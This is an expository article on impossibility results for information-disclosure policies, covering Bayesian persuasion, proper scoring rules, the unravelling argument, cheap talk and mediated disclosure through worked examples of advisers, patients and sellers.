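# Impossibility results for information-disclosure policies

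## What is a disclosure policy, and what can be required of it?

An information-disclosure policy is a rule for what an informed party tells someone who has to make a decision. Schools that issue only coarse grades follow such a rule, as do regulators that publish some of what they know about the solvency of banks. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, surveys dozens of other cases, from medical testing to the placing of speed traps. People commonly ask whoever sets the rule to tell everything, not to lie, not to manipulate, and not to favour one possible decision over another. An impossibility result is a theorem that certain requirements of this kind cannot all be met at once.

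The theorems come from several fields. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a scoring method for weather forecasts that would leave a dishonest forecaster nothing to exploit. In 1981 economists published models of what an informed party with his own interests will say when he may withhold information but not lie, and in 1982 a model of what he will say when he may say anything. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked what such a party would reveal if he could commit to a disclosure rule in advance, a problem now known as Bayesian persuasion. One small model can describe what these fields have in common.

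### The model

A sender knows the state of the world, and a receiver who doesn't know it must choose an action whose value to her depends on it. Before the sender speaks, both hold the same prior, which is the set of probabilities they assign to the possible states. The receiver knows the sender's policy. When she hears a message, she works out how probable each state now is and takes the action that looks best.

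In symbols, Ω is a finite set of states, μ₀ the prior over them, A the set of actions and S the set of messages. The receiver's payoff is u(a, ω) and the sender's is v(a, ω). A disclosure policy π attaches to each state ω a lottery over messages, so that π(s | ω) is the chance of message s when the state is ω. In the order that Kamenica gives, the sender chooses π and the receiver observes his choice; nature then draws ω from μ₀ and s from π; the receiver sees s and acts. By Bayes's rule her new belief, the posterior, is

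μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where the sum runs over all states ω′. She takes the action with the highest expected u under μₛ. A receiver who updates in this way is Bayesian.

Such lotteries are common in practice. For example, a grade that depends partly on attendance is a partly random report on ability. The sender also doesn't have to know the whole truth. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) points out that the state can be defined as the most informative thing the sender can find out.

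Suppose an adviser knows whether a treatment will work for a patient. The prior probability that it works is 0.3. If the patient accepts, she gains 1 if the treatment works and loses 1 if it does not. If she refuses, she gets zero. When she thinks it works with probability p, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to her, so she accepts if p is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent. By convention, which *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) also follows, ties are resolved in favor of the sender, here the adviser.) The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3.

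If the adviser says nothing, the patient's belief that the treatment works stays at 0.3, and she refuses it. If he says whether the treatment works, she accepts in the 30% of cases where it does. He might instead report only the result of a test that comes back positive 90% of the time when the treatment works and 20% of the time when it does not. A positive result then has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and moves her belief to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. A negative result moves it to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05. Weighted by their probabilities, the two posteriors average to 0.3, the prior. Posteriors average to the prior under every policy, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some policy.

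### Four requirements

Full disclosure requires the message to reveal everything the sender knows that could matter to the receiver. In the model, this means the receiver assigns probability 1 to the true state after every message. The crude test fails this requirement because it leaves her belief at 0.66 or 0.05 even though the adviser knows the true state.

Truthfulness requires the sender's report to match what he believes, but it doesn't restrict what he leaves out. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines this precisely by giving each message an accepted meaning of the form "the state is in the set Θ₀". The message is a lie if the true state is outside Θ₀, true if it is inside, and the whole truth if Θ₀ contains only the true state. Some philosophers would also require that a liar intend to deceive. Sobel does not, and he cites in support an experiment by Coleman and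 Kay in which subjects judged whether speakers in eight short stories had lied. Whether the speaker believed his own statement affected their judgments more than whether it was false or meant to deceive.

An adviser who knows that the treatment will fail, but tells the patient only that the crude test came back positive, has made a true but partial statement. Disclosure can also be full when every statement is false. Suppose the adviser says "it works" when the treatment does not work and "it does not work" when it does, and the patient knows he does this. She learns whether the treatment works, even though he always lies. Sobel proves more generally that relabelling the messages can turn any informative exchange of costless messages into one where the sender lies.

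Non-manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It also notes a minority view that manipulation cannot be defined. For disclosure policies, a narrower definition is enough. A policy is non-manipulative if the sender did not choose it to move the receiver toward the sender's preferred action. One test is whether the sender would have chosen a different policy if he had preferred the opposite action.

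Suppose an adviser earns a fee for each patient who accepts a treatment, and can either tell the patient everything or say nothing. No patients accept if he says nothing and 30% accept if he tells them everything, so he tells them everything. What he says is true and complete, but his reason is self-serving. If he were paid for refusals instead, he would say nothing, because all patients would then refuse, compared with 70% if he told them everything. He therefore fails the requirement as defined, although the patient has no complaint about what she learned. Anyone who finds this too strict may prefer to judge a message by its effects. For Sobel, a message deceives if it leaves the receiver further from the truth than another available message would have. By that standard, the paid adviser does not deceive, but the adviser who reports the positive test while knowing that the treatment will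 fail does, even though he does not lie.

The model leaves out some of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. The two statements carry the same information, so a Bayesian patient would respond to both in the same way.

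The last requirement, neutrality toward decisions, is that the policy must not serve some of the receiver's possible aims at the expense of others. This matters because the sender often does not know what the receiver wants. A second patient, for whom a failed treatment does four times as much harm as a successful one does good, accepts only if the probability of success is at least 0.8. The crude test never raises that probability above 0.66, so it is useless to her, whereas full disclosure would let her accept in the 30% of cases where the treatment works. A third patient, for whom success does four times as much good as failure does harm, accepts at 0.2 or above. She would accept without the test, but a negative result usefully stops her. An adviser who chooses this test is therefore also choosing which patients to help, even if he does not intend to.

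This requirement is closely related to Richard Jeffrey's value-free ideal in the philosophy of science, which holds that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to those who bear the consequences. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe enough to release, for example, depends on how harmful an error would be, and a probability of safety that is high enough for a trial on mice may be too low for children. Critics reply that producing the probability already involves choices of method, which carry their own risks of error. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends the ideal within limits, arguing that scientists can achieve it where their choices of method add little further uncertainty and the report is unlikely to be manipulated or misunderstood.

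### Reports of probability

Most advisers do not know the state and can at best offer a probability. A truthful report is then a number equal to the adviser's belief, which nobody else can inspect. Others can only wait for the outcome and pay him according to how his number compares with it. Such a payment rule is a proper scoring rule if the adviser maximises his expected payment by reporting his true belief, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term this way. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, follow most recent work in treating the score as a penalty to minimise, which changes only the sign.

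Brier's rule is the standard example. If the forecaster reports r, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, his penalty is (r − y)². Suppose he believes that the treatment works with probability 0.3. His expected penalty is

0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r² = (r − 0.3)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero only at r = 0.3, so reporting honestly gives him the lowest expected penalty, 0.21. The expected penalty rises to 0.25 if he reports 0.5, 0.30 if he reports 0, and 0.70 if he reports 1. Squaring the error is essential, because with the penalty |r − y| his expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4r, and his best report would be 0.

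However, the incentive to report honestly is small. Raising the report from 0.3 to 0.5, where the patient would accept, worsens his expected score by only 0.04. If he values her acceptance more than that, the rule will not stop him from misreporting. Strict propriety also doesn't determine which rule to use. All strictly proper rules rank the true forecast first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

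A record of forecasts is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Kamenica observes that a Bayesian receiver's beliefs are calibrated in expectation under any disclosure policy. In the treatment example, patients who hear of a positive crude test believe the treatment has a 66% chance of working, and it works for about 66% of them. Patients who hear nothing put the chance at 30%, and it works for 30% of them. A policy can therefore withhold any amount of information and still leave beliefs calibrated, and a forecaster who repeats the base rate every day can be perfectly calibrated.

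### How to read an impossibility theorem

A simple theorem from voting theory shows the parts of an impossibility result. Two voters must choose between two options, a and b. A rule is anonymous if it ignores who cast which ballot, neutral if it ignores what the options are called, and resolute if it always picks a single winner. (This neutrality is different from neutrality toward decisions, which concerns a receiver's aims.) No rule has all three properties, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives as a first example of an impossibility result. Suppose the first voter prefers a, the second prefers b, and a resolute rule picks a. If the voters trade ballots, the winner is still a by anonymity. But trading ballots has the same effect as trading the names of the options, so by neutrality the winner must be b, a contradiction.

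Here the requirements are anonymity, neutrality and resoluteness, and the domain is two voters and two options. The domain matters as much as the requirements, because with three voters majority rule has all three properties and the theorem is false. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) quotes the result that an anonymous and neutral rule that names one winner exists if and only if the number of options is not a sum of divisors, other than 1, of the number of voters.

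One should also check whether the theorem needs every requirement it lists, since dropping a requirement that follows from the others gains nothing. The voting theorem needs all three. Letting the first voter decide gives up only anonymity, letting a win every disagreement gives up only neutrality, and declaring a tie gives up only resoluteness. Each of these rules avoids the impossibility, but the proof doesn't show which requirement to give up.

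Sometimes the domain is one of the conditions. Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a social ranking. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) lists "unrestricted domain" as one of the theorem's four conditions, which means that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Restricting the rankings that people may hold can therefore avoid the impossibility, just as giving up any other condition can.

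### When all four requirements hold together

The natural starting point is a possibility result. Suppose that in each state ω the adviser sends the message whose accepted meaning is "the state is ω". Under suitable conditions, this policy of plainly reporting the true state meets all four requirements.

Each state has its own message, so the receiver learns the state and disclosure is full. The message means what the sender believes, so it is truthful. If the sender has no preferred action, he cannot have chosen the policy to bring one about. For neutrality, let u be any payoff function the receiver might have. In every state ω, she knows ω and so obtains the maximum of u(a, ω) over all actions a. No policy can give her more, so this one is at least as good for her as any other, whatever her payoff function.

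The last step used only full disclosure, so full disclosure implies neutrality here. Neutrality is a separate requirement only when something prevents the sender from revealing everything. The other three requirements are independent of one another. The adviser who speaks in a known code violates only truthfulness, the one who reveals everything for a fee violates only non-manipulation, and a disinterested adviser who says nothing violates only full disclosure.

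The result rests on these conditions:

- There is one receiver, and nobody else hears the message or has an interest in what it contains.
- She is Bayesian, shares the prior and knows the policy.
- Messages are unlimited: the sender has at least one for each state, and sending it costs nothing.
- The sender has no stake in her action, or else something other than his own interest binds him to the revealing policy.
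- The report does not affect what it reports.
- The state can be stated briefly enough for her to take it in.

The condition on messages is stronger than it looks. A sender who knows the receiver's payoffs can recommend an action, so however many states there are, a patient who will either accept or refuse needs only two messages. But such a recommendation suits one set of aims, so neutrality may require as many messages as there are states.

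Commitment alone does not satisfy the condition on the sender's stake, because a sender who may commit to any policy can choose one that favours him. The constraint has to come from outside and cover enough of his choices. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 United States Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. The prosecutor in their example must disclose only the evidence he has, and he still decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, which affects how much there will be to disclose.

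The impossibility theorems on disclosure arise when one of these conditions fails. No theorem appears to combine full disclosure, non-manipulation and neutrality toward decisions under those names. The closest is in Rosenthal's *Identification Design* (2025), which replaces the Bayesian receiver with one who has no prior and ranks each action by its worst case among the possibilities that the disclosed data allow.

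In his opening example, a researcher holds data on a treatment, its outcomes and one background characteristic of the subjects. A policymaker who saw all of it would work out that the average outcome is 0.25 without treatment and 0.125 with it, and would decline to treat. The researcher instead publishes only the figures for treatment and outcome, all of them accurate. The worst case consistent with those figures is 0.05 without treatment and 0.10 with it, so the cautious policymaker treats.

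Rosenthal proves that a researcher can get the receiver to take any action he likes, whatever the true data, exactly when all her actions have the same worst-case payoff before any disclosure. In these cases he needs to conceal at most one dimension of the information, so almost full disclosure does not protect her from manipulation. Knowing what the researcher wants and expecting him to choose his disclosure accordingly does not help her either, because that knowledge rules out none of the possibilities the published data leave open.

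## When will someone with a stake in the outcome disclose everything?

A sender with no stake in the receiver's action met all four requirements by reporting the state. Suppose now that he has a stake and isn't bound to a policy. He learns the state, then sends whichever message brings the response he likes best. The receiver has no announced policy to rely on, so she must work out what a sender with his interests would say in each state. The two are in equilibrium when he cannot do better with a different message in any state, she cannot do better with a different action after any message, and her beliefs follow by Bayes's rule from how he actually chooses messages.

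Whether someone with a stake in the outcome discloses everything depends mostly on whether he can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication by this question. Work on messages that the receiver can verify began with Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Work on costless messages that the receiver cannot verify, which economists call cheap talk, goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

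### The unravelling argument

Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and only the seller knows which. Buyers compete for the item, so its price equals the quality they expect. The seller can either show a certificate of quality, which he cannot forge, or say nothing.

If every seller said nothing, the price would be the average, 2.5. A seller with quality 3 or 4 would do better by showing his certificate. Once both do so, buyers can infer from silence that the quality is 1 or 2, and the price of an uncertified item falls to 1.5. A seller with quality 2 then gains by showing his certificate. That leaves only quality 1, which buyers can infer from the seller's silence. The parties reason through these steps before anyone speaks, so buyers learn the quality every time.

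No outcome other than full disclosure is an equilibrium. If two or more qualities led to the same message, the price would be their average, and the seller with the best item in the group would rather prove its quality. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes this as the stronger half of the classical argument. The weaker half is that full disclosure is an equilibrium, even if sellers may make any true statement, such as "the quality is at least 2". Buyers can read each statement as referring to the worst quality consistent with it. "At least 2" then fetches a price of 2, so no seller gains by being vague.

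So a sender with a stake discloses everything, even when his only constraint is that he cannot forge evidence. Truthfulness is built into the model, and neutrality toward decisions follows from full disclosure. Whether the seller manipulates anyone depends on how one judges manipulation. His motive is self-serving, but an owner who wanted a low valuation, say for tax purposes, would also end up disclosing everything, except that the owner with quality 4 would now be the one who stays silent. The other side learns the same thing whether he wants a high or a low valuation.

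The argument assumes that every seller has evidence, that showing it costs nothing and that buyers can verify it. Buyers must know in which direction the seller wants to move their beliefs, and they must draw the right conclusion from silence. The seller must also strictly prefer that buyers think better of his item, a condition that both Grossman and Milgrom impose.

Without the last condition, disclosure may not be full. Suppose an adviser who earns a fee for each acceptance knows that a treatment's chance of success is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability. A patient who accepts at 0.5 or above will accept in both cases, so the adviser loses nothing by proving only that the chance is better than even. A patient who accepts only at 0.8 or above would estimate the chance at 0.75 from that statement and refuse, even when the truth is 0.9. If the adviser did not know which patient he faced,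 he would want to prove the 0.9 whenever he could, and disclosure would be full again. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) similarly justifies assuming that every improvement in a buyer's opinion raises the chance of a sale by giving the buyer an alternative whose value the seller does not know.

### Missing evidence and hidden motives

Cost is the simplest obstacle to full disclosure. If a certificate costs 1.2, a seller with quality 2 would keep only 0.8 after paying for it. Buyers never pay less than 1 for an uncertified item, so he doesn't buy a certificate. In one equilibrium, items of quality 1 and 2 sell uncertified for 1.5, while the sellers of 3 and 4 pay for certificates.

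Ronald Dye examined a different obstacle in 1985, which is that the sender may have no evidence and no way to prove that he has none. Suppose half the sellers, at random, lack a certificate. If those who can prove quality 1 or 2 hide it, the price of an uncertified item is

(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.5) / 0.75 ≈ 2.17,

where 0.5 is the share of sellers without certificates, 2.5 is their average quality, 0.25 is the share who are hiding one, and 1.5 is the average quality they hide. At 2.17 a seller with quality 2 is right to hide it, and a seller with quality 3 is right to show it. The sellers who honestly have nothing to show provide cover for those who do. They also pay for it when their items are good, since a seller with quality 4 and no certificate gets 2.17 too.

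Disclosure improves as certificates become more common, but it is never full while buyers have any doubt about whether a seller has one. If 90% of sellers have certificates, only those with quality 1 items hide them, and an uncertified item sells for about 1.46. At 99% it sells for about 1.06, which is still more than a seller could get by proving that an item is quality 1. If every item had to be tested and buyers knew it had been, sellers could no longer hide low quality by appearing to have no certificate.

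However, a sender cannot always withhold information just because the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the receiver treats every claim with the greatest possible scepticism and learns everything the sender discovered.

Hidden motives block unravelling even when everyone has evidence. Onuchic has in mind brokers whose clients know that the brokers earn commissions, but not how much they earn on each product. To adapt the example, suppose the price of the item is fixed and the chance of a sale is a quarter of the quality the buyer expects. A sale earns the seller 1 or costs him 1, with equal probability, and the buyer does not know which. A sale might cost the seller something because it displaces another with a larger commission.

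A seller who profits from the sale shows qualities 3 and 4 and hides 1 and 2, while a seller who loses from it does the reverse. When the buyer sees no evidence, the item could be a bad one that the seller wants to sell or a good one that he doesn't. This happens half the time, and her estimate then stays at 2.5. Neither kind of seller would gain by changing what he discloses. Onuchic proves that every equilibrium leaves something undisclosed when the seller might either profit or lose from the sale, and that full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the buyer can see his motive.

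Requiring an adviser to reveal his interests gets him to disclose what he already knows, but it also weakens his reason to find anything out. In the example, a seller with hidden motives makes the sale 75% of the time when he profits from it and 50% of the time when he loses from it, so he earns an average of 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If he knew nothing about the item, he would make the sale 62.5% of the time in both cases and earn zero. He would also earn zero if he knew the quality and the buyer knew his motive, because he would then disclose everything. Buyers' posteriors average to the prior, so full disclosure doesn't change how often he sells when the chance of sale rises in a straight line with expected quality.

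Being informed is worth 0.125 to the seller when his motives are hidden and nothing when they are visible. If research costs anything, a seller with visible motives does none. Onuchic proves this for linear demand, both with and without commitment to a disclosure rule. An adviser can therefore disclose everything he knows and still tell the buyer nothing, because he chose not to learn anything.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

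Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the assumption about receivers in a laboratory version of the game. Senders held private information that they could disclose or withhold, and receivers chose an action in response. The experimenters also asked senders what they thought receivers would do, and asked receivers for their own beliefs, so they could tell whose reasoning departed from the theory.

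Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted consistently with their stated beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of what senders had left out. This suggests that senders understood the game and responded sensibly to these receivers.

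In the market for certified items, a buyer who treated silence as no news would pay 2.5 for an uncertified item. Sellers with qualities 1 and 2 would stay silent, and she would overpay by 1 on average. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when there was no repeated feedback, so a buyer who regularly learned what silent sellers had been hiding might do better. But many buyers never find out, or buy only once. For them, a rule that requires disclosure provides the information that the unravelling argument assumes they would get by being sceptical of silence.

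### When proving the truth brings no reward

In the examples so far, the seller of a good item has always wanted buyers to know that it is good, but some informed parties do not want to reveal their information. If a customer proves to a monopolist exactly how much he values a product, the monopolist will charge him that much. Ali and colleagues study cases like this, where the receiver's response to full information leaves the sender with no gain.

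Let a customer's value for a product be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. He is the sender, and the monopolist, who has no costs and sets a price after hearing from him, is the receiver. He may make any true statement about his value. At least three equilibria exist:

| What customers disclose | Share who buy | Customers' average gain | Monopolist's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
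| Whether their value is at least 0.5 | 75% | 0.156 | 0.313 |
| Their exact value | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second equilibrium, the monopolist charges 0.5 to customers who prove that their value is at least 0.5, and 0.25 to everyone else. A customer with a value of 0.8 pays 0.5. He cannot claim a value below 0.5, because statements must be true. If he says anything else, the monopolist assumes he has the highest value consistent with his statement and charges that, so he gains nothing. The same response supports the other two equilibria. Scepticism led to full disclosure in the certificate market, but here it deters any departure from whatever amount of disclosure the parties expect.

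The theorem of Ali and colleagues covers many more outcomes than these. Take any pair of average payoffs, one for the sender and one for the receiver, that some disclosure policy would produce if the sender could commit to it in advance. The theorem says that an equilibrium without commitment comes as close to that pair as one likes. It requires three assumptions:

- The sender never strictly gains from revealing his type completely, compared with leaving the receiver in any state of uncertainty that includes the truth. (His type is the private information he holds.)
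- Every message contains a worst-case type, one that no other type able to send the message would want to be taken for.
- A small change in the receiver's beliefs can steer her to a response close to any of her best ones, and her own payoff varies continuously with her beliefs.

The theorem also requires types to be spread over a continuum. Ali and colleagues show how it can fail when there are only two. Suppose the customer's value is 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. Without information, the monopolist charges 2 and the customer gains nothing. The customer would do better if a policy grouped all the low-value customers with an equal number of high-value ones, because the monopolist would be willing to charge this group 1. But a high-value customer who can choose his message will always join the group with the lower price. That group then contains too many high-value customers, so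 the monopolist charges 2 again. With a continuum, or with many types that are each improbable, the groups can be divided so that hardly anyone has this choice.

The first assumption is the one that separates these cases from the certificate market, where the best seller in any group wants to leave it and full disclosure is the only equilibrium. Where all three assumptions hold, full disclosure is at most one outcome among many, and the theory does not determine which will occur. Ali and colleagues apply this to a dispute over whether insurers should be allowed to base contracts on genetic information that customers volunteer. Allowing it might bring customers close to the best result that any disclosure policy could give them, or leave them worse off than if they could disclose nothing. In 2008 the United States Congress prohibited health insurers from using genetic test results this way,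 and the case for such a law depends on which equilibrium one expects.

### Evidence that passes through a mediator

Unravelling works only if the evidence goes straight to the receiver, who makes the decision. In *Mediated Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) add a mediator who receives the sender's evidence and sends the receiver a signal. The receiver sees only this signal, and the mediator commits to a rule for choosing it before the sender learns the state.

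Suppose the adviser earns a fee when the patient accepts a treatment that works with probability 0.3, and he can prove whether it works. If he deals with her directly, the unraveling argument applies and she accepts only when it works, which is 30% of the time. Now suppose a mediator promises to recommend acceptance whenever the adviser proves that the treatment works, and one time in seven when he proves that it fails. If he submits nothing, the mediator recommends refusal.

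An adviser who knows that the treatment will fail now submits the proof, since a one-in-seven chance of a fee is better than none. The mediator recommends the treatment in 0.3 + 0.7/7 = 40% of cases. It works in three quarters of these, so the patient follows the recommendation. The adviser has disclosed everything to the mediator, but the patient has learned less than she would have learned from the adviser directly.

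Whitmeyer and Zhang call an outcome obedient if the receiver is willing to follow the recommendations that produce it. They say that evidence has complete provability if every type of sender has some message that only he can send. When the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, and there are finitely many types, actions and messages, they prove that the following are equivalent:

- The evidence has complete provability.
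- Whatever the receiver's payoffs, some mediator can bring about every obedient outcome.
- Whatever the receiver's payoffs, mediation can give the sender as much as he could get by committing to a disclosure policy himself.

The example shows why the first implies the others. The mediator learns the state from the proofs, obscures it as much as the rule requires, and punishes silence with the action the adviser likes least. The converse is clearest when the adviser can prove that the treatment fails but not that it works. If it fails, he can still send whatever he would have sent if it worked, and the mediator would have to respond in the same way. The mediator would therefore recommend acceptance at least as often for failing treatments as for working ones. Such recommendations could never raise the patient's belief that the treatment works above 0.3, so she would always refuse, although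 a policy that depended directly on the state could persuade her to accept.

If the sender's payoff also depends on his type, complete provability is no longer enough. It must also be true that no two types rank a pair of actions in strictly opposite ways. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove this under a further condition that excludes certain coincidental ties. The mediator needs a response to silence that every type dislikes, and none exists if some sellers want the sale and others want to prevent it.

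Complete provability therefore does not determine how much a receiver will learn. It leads to full disclosure when a sender with known motives speaks to her directly, but it also lets an intermediary bring about either full disclosure or any amount of concealment the receiver will accept.

### When nothing can be proved

When an adviser can't back up his claims with evidence, even a small difference in interests rules out full disclosure. Suppose the best dose of a drug for a patient is a number ω, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The adviser knows ω, and the patient chooses the dose a. The patient's payoff is −(a − ω)². The adviser's is −(a − ω − b)², where b = 1/20, so he would always like her to take 1/20 more than is best for her.

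If he revealed ω in every case, she would take that dose. But when the best dose was 0.50, he would rather send the message for 0.55. She would notice the habit and subtract 0.05, and he would respond by adding more. So no language that gives each dose its own message is stable, and the same reasoning applies to any fixed positive b, however small.

A coarser language can be stable because any exaggeration must be a large one. Sobel and Crawford prove that equilibrium messages always amount to dividing the range of states into intervals and reporting which one contains the true state. Kono and Kandori's (2021) corrigendum to *Strategic Information Transmission* corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

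In the dosing example the intervals can be calculated. On hearing an interval, the patient takes its midpoint. At a cut between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise he would prefer the wrong message for some states close to the cut. His preferred dose at the cut, which is the cut plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If three successive cuts are x, y and z, this means

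y + b = ½[(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2], and so z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one before by 4b, which is 1/5 when b = 1/20. If there are N intervals and the first has length d, the lengths add up to Nd + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. With b = 1/20, this means N(N − 1) must be less than 10, so there can be at most three intervals. With three, the lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, and the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15.

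The patient takes 1/15 on hearing "low", 3/10 on hearing "middle" and 11/15 on hearing "high". When the best dose is 2/15, the cut between "low" and "middle", the adviser would like her to take 2/15 + 1/20 = 11/60. She takes 4/60 if he says "low" and 18/60 if he says "middle". Both doses are 7/60 from his target, so he is indifferent between the two messages. At 7/15, the cut between "middle" and "high", he would like her to take 31/60, and both messages lead to doses 13/60 away. Between the cuts, he strictly prefers the true message.

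The intervals grow longer toward the top because the adviser wants to push the dose upward. A claim that the dose should be low goes against his interest and can be fairly precise, whereas a claim that it should be high has to cover more than half the range. With b = 1/100, up to seven intervals are possible. When b is 1/4 or more, there is only one, and he can tell her nothing. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

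In this equilibrium, the adviser tells the truth without disclosing everything, for example by saying only that the best dose lies between 2/15 and 7/15. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, call such a policy truthful information hiding and distinguish it from policies that randomise, which can arise when the sender is able to commit.

Consulting several advisers does not lead to full revelation if the equilibrium must survive small errors in what they observe. Lu (2017) extends the model to several advisers and finds that the equilibria that survive such errors still divide the states into intervals. A receiver does well to choose advisers whose biases are small and opposite.

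The adviser is also worse off for not being believed. The patient's loss, measured by average squared error, is 0.0159 with three intervals, 0.0233 with two, and 0.0833 when she ignores him, which is always an equilibrium. In each case the adviser's average loss is higher than hers by b², or 0.0025, so his lowest loss in equilibrium is 0.0184. If he could commit to reporting ω truthfully, her loss would be zero and his would be only 0.0025.

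## Can a policy that never lies still manipulate?

The adviser in the dosing example would do better if he could commit to reporting the truth. An adviser who earns a fee for each acceptance would commit to something other than full disclosure. Suppose he can bind himself to any disclosure policy before he learns whether the treatment works. The patient knows which policy he chose and why, and she reasons about it perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that he would choose a policy under which he never says anything false but gets twice as many acceptances as he would from full disclosure.

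### What Bayes's rule rules out and what it permits

The rule that posteriors must average to the prior is what Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. If P(s) is the overall probability of message s, the proof takes one line:

Σₛ P(s) μₛ(ω) = Σₛ π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) = μ₀(ω).

The last step holds because the probabilities of the messages in state ω add up to 1. So no policy, however slanted, can make a patient who shares the adviser's prior more optimistic on average, and if some messages raise her hopes, others must lower them.

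But the adviser's fee depends on the patient's actions, which don't change in proportion to her beliefs. Suppose the treatment works with probability 0.3, and she accepts it if she thinks that probability is at least 0.5. The adviser commissions a test that is always positive when the treatment works and is positive three times in seven when it doesn't, and he reports every result. Of 100 patients, the treatment would work for 30, who all test positive, and fail for 70, of whom 30 test positive. A patient with a positive result correctly concludes that her chances are even, and accepts. The other 40 learn that the treatment would fail, and refuse. Acceptance is 60%, compared with 30% under full disclosure, although nobody has a false belief about the test.

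The figure of 3/7 comes from choosing her posterior beliefs first, then using Bayes's rule to find the test that produces them. The adviser wants her belief to reach 0.5 as often as possible, so he moves it to 0.5 with probability w and to zero otherwise. Bayes plausibility requires 0.5w = 0.3, so w is 0.6. These posteriors require the chance of a positive result when the treatment fails to be 0.6 × 0.5/0.7, or 3/7.

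A patient who refuses is certain that she is right to. If the treatment would have worked for some of those who refuse, the adviser could give them positive results instead, which would make positive results both more common and more credible. A patient who accepts is exactly indifferent between accepting and refusing, because otherwise the adviser could give positive results to a few more patients for whom the treatment would fail, and they would still accept. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for much more general problems. Here, the advice in favour of the treatment is worth nothing to the patient, because her 30 gains and 30 losses cancel out. Her average payoff is zero, the same as if she refused without any advice, whereas full disclosure would give her 0.3.

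The policy also fails neutrality toward decisions. A patient who accepts only at a probability of 0.8 or higher will refuse whatever the test shows. A patient who accepts at 0.2 gains from the test, because in 40% of cases a negative result leads her to refuse.

If the adviser could neither commit nor prove his results, he would call every result positive and the patient would ignore him. But a weaker form of commitment is enough. Kamenica notes that the outcomes are the same if the sender publicly chooses how much he will learn and then decides which findings to reveal, as long as he cannot falsify them. The patient treats a missing result as a bad one, so unravelling leads him to reveal whatever he found. A law that made him disclose all his results would therefore not change the 60%, because he persuades her through his choice of test. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way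 of communicating, with or without commitment, would gain him more.

### The concave envelope

The same method works for any sender. It starts with a graph of his expected payoff against the receiver's belief p. The adviser's payoff is zero when p is below 0.5 and one otherwise. A policy that splits the receiver's prior into two posteriors gives the sender the weighted average of his payoffs at those two beliefs. This average is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. His best policy uses the pair of points whose line is highest at the prior.

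Taking the highest line at every prior gives a curve called the concave envelope, the lowest concave function that never falls below the original graph. For the adviser, it rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, with height 2p, and then stays flat. He gets 0.6 at a prior of 0.3 and would get 0.2 at a prior of 0.1. At priors of 0.5 or above, the envelope matches the original graph, so he gains nothing by disclosing information and can stay silent.

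The sender gains from persuasion whenever the envelope lies above the graph at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this happens if he could learn something he would want to share and the receiver is not close to indifferent at the prior. If she would refuse anyway, bad news leaves him no worse off, so he can send it often enough that good news, when he sends it, changes her mind.

### When full disclosure is the sender's best policy anyway

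If the graph of the sender's payoff is convex, meaning that it curves upward, the highest line joins its two ends, so the sender does best by revealing the state. If the graph is concave, he does best by saying nothing.

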